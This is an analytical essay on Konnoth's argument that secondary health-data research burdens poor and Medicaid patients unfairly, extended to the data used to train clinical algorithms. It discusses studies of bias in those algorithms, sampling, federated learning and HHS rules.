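Konnoth also relies on the courts to restrain majorities, and cites Iceland as evidence that they can. In 2003 its Supreme Court ruled against a scheme that put citizens' health records into a database run by a private company, deCODE, unless they opted out. But a young woman brought the case to keep her dead father's records out, so one person's right to refuse restrained the majority, and under democratic consent individuals mostly give up that right.

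American patients would have less legal protection. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the US Supreme Court allowed New York to keep a database of people prescribed certain drugs. The Court also reviews laws that burden the poor less strictly than laws that classify people by race.

Medicaid patients would be safer if the law had to treat everyone's records alike, because voters could not then raise the risk to others without raising their own. But a majority can repeal that rule unless the constitution protects it. The rule would also produce only equal burdens, while vertical equity would require the better-off to vote to take on a larger share. The present climate is not promising. In *The Law of Health Equity*, Persad (2026) reports growing hostility to health equity since 2025 from federal courts, agencies and the executive branch, though many states and localities still support it.

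### The case for using the best data

Defenders of research benefit start from the harm patients suffer when a study is late or never happens. If a blood thinner causes dangerous bleeds in people with weak kidneys, every month of delay hurts more of them. The draft cites writers who would drop informed consent for secondary research because such research burdens patients very little, and because patients already have no say in matters such as which sources their doctors consult. If the burden is that small, it hardly matters who bears it, and researchers should use whichever records are best and cheapest.

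The government often holds the records that researchers need. Medicaid pays for about four in ten American births, so its files are an obvious place to look for evidence that a drug harms pregnant women or their babies. If researchers looked elsewhere, poor women would be among the first to suffer. I think this is the best reason to be wary of Konnoth's second remedy, and his condition that the results be unbiased only partly addresses it.

 

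Many ethicists add that everyone has a duty to contribute, for the same reasons of benefit, redistribution and solidarity that Konnoth sees as the basis of the income tax. *Citizen science or scientific citizenship?* instead treats willingness to share one's data as a praiseworthy virtue, at least until medical confidentiality endangers society.

The duty to contribute data fits badly with the preference for cheap data. If everyone owes data, researchers who rely repeatedly on Medicaid's files are excusing most people from that duty. Those files are also cheap partly because researchers do not pay for the risk to patients. If that risk is as small as the defenders of research believe, better-off people have little reason to object to sharing it.

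Konnoth and the defenders of research should therefore mostly agree on collecting data from more people. Wider reporting could also give academic scientists some of the records that, as Enriquez-Sarano points out, private companies now sell. Konnoth and the defenders will disagree about sampling, because sparing poor patients can reduce precision.

A duty to contribute data that is based on benefit also requires that people actually benefit. The draft says that everyone who contributes data should have equal access to the treatments that result. An uninsured woman who cannot afford a drug that her records helped make safer can reasonably deny that she owes her data.

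## What the argument means for data that train clinical algorithms

The benefits of research on patients' records now include software as well as drugs. In the introduction to the published article, Konnoth asks that the people who treat worse-off patients have and use clinical decision support and "smart devices that learn from iterative algorithms." Most of the evidence on how clinical algorithms affect poor patients appeared after 2017, so applying his argument to the data that train them goes further than he did. Critics who see the opposite problem would also dispute this application.

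### The case that poor patients are missing

These critics think algorithms fail poor and minority patients because developers have too little data on them. Lee and Viswanath (2020), in *Big Data in Context*, call this lack of data "data absenteeism." They cite a comparison of 51 American biobanks, which store biological samples for research. Hispanic people made up 7 percent of enrollees but 18 percent of the population. Fitness trackers and health apps also miss people who cannot afford the device or the monthly phone bill. If an agency uses software to decide who gets help, the records used to train it may leave out the people who need help most.

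Price (2021) argues in *Problematic Interactions Between AI and Health Privacy* that privacy law is partly to blame. Asking every patient for permission is expensive, and the other legal routes to the data have costs too. A small number of institutions therefore collect and share much of the data, and algorithms learn from whoever those institutions happen to treat. If researchers also tried to spare poor patients, as Konnoth wants, those patients would become even scarcer in the data.

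But Price also gives Konnoth some support. Researchers have used AI to re-identify most of the people in datasets of physical activity from fitness trackers, even after identifying details had been removed. As re-identification gets easier, the information burden grows for everyone whose records are in circulation.

The best-known evidence that patients are missing from training data concerns geography. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined 74 studies from 2015 through 2019 that used data from US patients to train diagnostic software, such as programs that read medical scans. They could identify the patients' states in 56 of the studies. Of these, 22 included patients from California, 15 from Massachusetts and 14 from New York. No other state was represented in more than five studies, and 34 states were represented in none. According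 to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, 71 percent of the 56 studies used data from at least one of the top three states.

The absent states include Mississippi, West Virginia and Louisiana, which are among the poorest. But the study counts places rather than patients, and a hospital in the Bronx may treat many more Medicaid patients than one in a wealthy suburb of a missing state. The count is also old, though some researchers still rely on the same few sources. For example, the emergency department model in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV, a popular database from a single Boston hospital.

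Kaushal and colleagues want nationwide data sharing. Konnoth could agree to that, as long as it brings in better-off patients as well.

### How an algorithm goes wrong

Suppose a hospital trains software on the records of 100,000 past patients to predict who will have a stroke within a year. Only 5,000 of them were on Medicaid, and 1 percent of both Medicaid and other patients had a stroke, so 50 of the 1,000 strokes were in Medicaid patients. Training adjusts the software to reduce its total errors. A warning sign that matters mainly in those 50 cases will barely affect that total, so the software may never learn to use it.

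Adding more Medicaid patients helps less if their records have gaps. Patients who skip appointments for lack of money, or who move between clinics, leave incomplete records, and the software may treat a missing diagnosis as a sign of good health. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, describes Juhn and colleagues' 2022 study of children with asthma. Records were missing for 41 percent of the poorer children and 24 percent of the better-off ones. The models' balanced error rate, which averages the error rates for children with and without the predicted outcome, was 35 percent higher for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

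An algorithm can also learn to predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined commercial software that hospitals used to choose patients for a program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. It automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for the program, and doctors considered whether to enroll those above the 55th.

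The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But average annual costs were $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because Black patients received less care. The software therefore underestimated how sick they were. At the 97th percentile of its risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

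To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically flagged group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also trained new versions of the software on the hospital's data. An algorithm's label is the outcome it learns to predict. Changing the label from total costs to active chronic conditions raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. A label that combined costs and health then reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure.

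The researchers reduced the bias without adding any patients, although people often cite this study as evidence that minority patients are missing from training data. Everyone in the sample had commercial insurance or Medicare, so the study is not direct evidence about Medicaid. The same problem could easily arise in Medicaid, though, because spending reflects the care people get, and poor people often get less than they need.

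The study also complicates Konnoth's wish to use less data from worse-off patients. The researchers needed detailed records on Black patients to show that the software was biased against them. They had to know patients' race and link their claims to diagnoses and lab results.

### Newer results by race, income and insurance

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and little of it compares patients by income. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* (2025), one of the few direct comparisons by insurance, found that its model worked equally well for Medicaid and privately insured patients at one hospital. The model did worse for Hispanic patients. The researchers think this is probably because doctors had under-recorded postpartum depression in that group, which left the model fewer diagnoses to learn from.

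The model in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (2025) scored 0.85 for White patients and 0.82 for Black patients. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who gets the cancer above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the racial gap is partly due to the database having more White patients. But the model also scored lower for patients aged 65 and over (0.82) than for those aged 50 to 64 (0.86). Since most pancreatic cancers occur in older people, a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the age gap.

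Knowing a patient's race can help or hurt, depending on how developers use it. When the researchers behind the Boston emergency department model included race as an input, the model missed more of the Black and Hispanic patients who needed admission. By contrast, Kennedy reports in *Researchers Propose Framework to Ensure Equitable Healthcare Algorithms* that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, argue that algorithms need information on race so that developers can correct bias. As a compromise, developers can use race to test a model without including it as an input.

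Razzano's review covers 17 studies that used AI to find problems such as unstable housing or hunger among low-income patients. Several found that their models performed differently by income or race, but few tested a model on patients from another location. These studies show that algorithms sometimes fail poor patients, but not how often.

### Too much data in one place and too little in another

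Konnoth and his critics can both be right, because they are mostly talking about different databases. A woman on Medicaid may be in a national claims file that researchers use repeatedly, but she may have no scans at a leading academic hospital, no blood sample in a biobank and no smartwatch. She then carries the burden of secondary research without being in the detailed data that would make new tools accurate for patients like her.

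Three recent models show how much the balance of burden and benefit can vary.

The fairest arrangement is probably the one that uses the most data from poor people. Razzano describes a model that Patel and colleagues (2025) built from the records of 14.2 million Medicaid recipients. It predicts which patients will complete recommended care, so that outreach workers know whom to contact, and it beat outreach without predictions by 32.5 percentage points. Researchers can normally use such records without asking the patients. But the patients who carry this burden are also the patients the model is meant to help, so Konnoth's complaint about free-riding barely applies here.

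*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes Franklin, a model that predicts a person's medical costs over a year. Franklin is meant to improve on the formula CMS uses to adjust payments for more than 65 million Americans. The researchers trained it on Medicare claims from older people living in the community and excluded anyone who also had Medicaid, because CMS's formula already handles those people separately. As a result, the poorest Medicare patients avoid the burden of having their data used, but any improvement in accuracy goes to other people first.

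Costs are a sensible label for Franklin, since it is meant to set payments. But if a group gets too little care, even an accurate formula will predict low costs for that group and give insurers less money to treat its members. Patients would benefit from Franklin only indirectly, for example if fairer payments made insurers more willing to enroll sick people.

The University of California, Davis, built its model from the health records and claims of its health system, which has 160,000 patients. The model predicts who will need a hospital stay or emergency visit within a year, so that staff can offer help earlier. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) reports that the ethics board exempted the study from informed consent and that the team checked the predictions for bias by race, gender and neighborhood. Patients in the system supply the data and can get the help,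 while people who use other clinics do neither. A model trained at UC Davis may also work badly for those people if their clinic later buys it.

### What sparing poor patients could cost them

Konnoth's condition for sparing poor patients is that income does not affect the result. This is much harder to meet for an algorithm than for a study of one side effect, because a clinical algorithm may draw on hundreds of details, any of which could work differently in poor patients. Developers have to test the algorithm on poor patients to find out. If they skip the test and guess wrong, the algorithm will miss diagnoses in the same patients whose privacy was protected.

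Konnoth concedes part of this problem in the draft, where he says that sharing the benefits fairly may require collecting data from marginalized people, which would add to the privacy burden on a group that is often already worse off. He leaves the choice to democratic debate, in which poor patients would again be a minority.

More data collection may not help these patients either. In *Addressing Medicine's Dark Matter*, Rose, Díaz and Díaz (2022) agree that marginalized groups are missing from clinical data, but warn that some communities already feel watched too closely. They compare the problem to "stop-and-frisk" policing, in which more observation did not mean better treatment. They want researchers to ask why people are missing. An immigrant who avoids the clinic because Medicaid shared records with ICE will not appear in the clinic's data, even if the clinic collects more on everyone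 else.

The same conflict appears in Konnoth's 2018 article on poverty data. Konnoth wants more accurate information on who is poor, both for research and to fit care to patients' circumstances. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient has no working refrigerator can account for this before prescribing insulin. Developers need this information too, because they cannot check whether an algorithm fails poor patients without knowing which patients are poor.

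But officials could use Konnoth's proposed cross-checks with employers and benefit programs against the same patients. Lee and Viswanath cite Indiana, where some people lost Medicaid after an automated system wrongly found that they had failed to cooperate.

A rougher measure of poverty may be enough for testing algorithms. In the asthma study, Juhn and colleagues used the HOUSES index, which estimates a family's economic position from property records on its home. The index can miss a family that has just lost its income, but researchers can use it to sort thousands of children into richer and poorer groups without contacting their parents' employers.

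### Using fewer records for the same test

Careful sampling can reduce the conflict. Suppose developers want to estimate the share of pancreatic cancers their software detects among Medicaid patients, to within four percentage points. If the true share is 80 percent, they need about 380 patients who had the cancer. If one patient in 1,000 gets it during the study, a random sample would have to include about 380,000 people to find that many.

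Developers could instead take 380 patients with the cancer and 1,500 without it. They would use the first group to measure how often the software misses a case and the second to measure how often it raises a false alarm. The test then needs fewer than 2,000 records rather than 380,000. Training usually takes many more records than testing, so a smaller test does not remove the burden. Someone must also search the larger file to find the cancer patients, though the agency that holds the records could do that by computer without releasing everyone's data.

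Testing a model once is not enough, however. Yelpaala, Gibbons and colleagues warn in *The Role of Data in Public Health and Health Innovation* that a model that starts out worse for an underrepresented group may also deteriorate faster for that group as conditions change. Developers would have to keep testing the model on records from new poor patients, which conflicts with Konnoth's hope of using poor patients' records less.

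### Leaving the records where they are

Another approach is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator. The coordinator combines these changes and returns an improved version. This extends the idea behind Sentinel, which Konnoth's draft calls a "nascent, primitive model" for reaching data spread across private organizations. Razzano mentions federated networks as a way to study social conditions across many hospitals.

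Federated learning avoids creating a single copy of everyone's records that hackers could steal, but its updates can still reveal information about patients. Price notes that some software can also extract details about real people from synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones.

It could also leave out the same people as before. Hospitals need technical staff to take part, and Lee and Viswanath cite a study in which rural public health leaders in four western states had little experience with data analysis. A network limited to well-equipped hospitals would protect its patients' records but still produce software that works badly in a rural clinic. Poorer clinics would need outside funding to join.

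### Getting the benefit to the people who supplied the data

Federal rules deal more with bias in finished tools than with whose data should train them. A 2024 HHS rule bars organizations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through clinical decision tools. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Income is not one of the traits the rule lists. The cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would have missed it.

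Another HHS rule required makers of certified record software to tell users about the data used to build some predictive tools. That could help a clinic see whether a tool was trained on data from patients like its own. In December 2025, however, HHS proposed dropping the requirement. Neither rule gives people a right to benefit from tools trained on their records.

A guarantee of access would fit Konnoth's argument well. If a company trains software on Medicaid records, for example, CMS could require it to offer the software cheaply to clinics that treat Medicaid patients. Without a condition like this, poor patients may well go without the software. In the National Academy of Medicine's *Health Technology for All*, researchers describe access to health technology as following existing patterns of discrimination.

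But people who have the technology may still be unable to use it. In a study of adults with diabetes in Northern California, patients from racial minorities logged on to their online health records less often than other patients and needed new passwords more often. Lee and Viswanath describe a randomized trial in which disadvantaged people went online more after they were given computers, internet service, training and a simple website. The trial's results suggest that a guarantee should pay for training and support as well as the software.

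Software that finds people in need also does them little good if nobody then helps them. Only one of the 17 studies in Razzano's review tested a structured response to the problems it identified. That response was a program that offered financial help to cancer patients.
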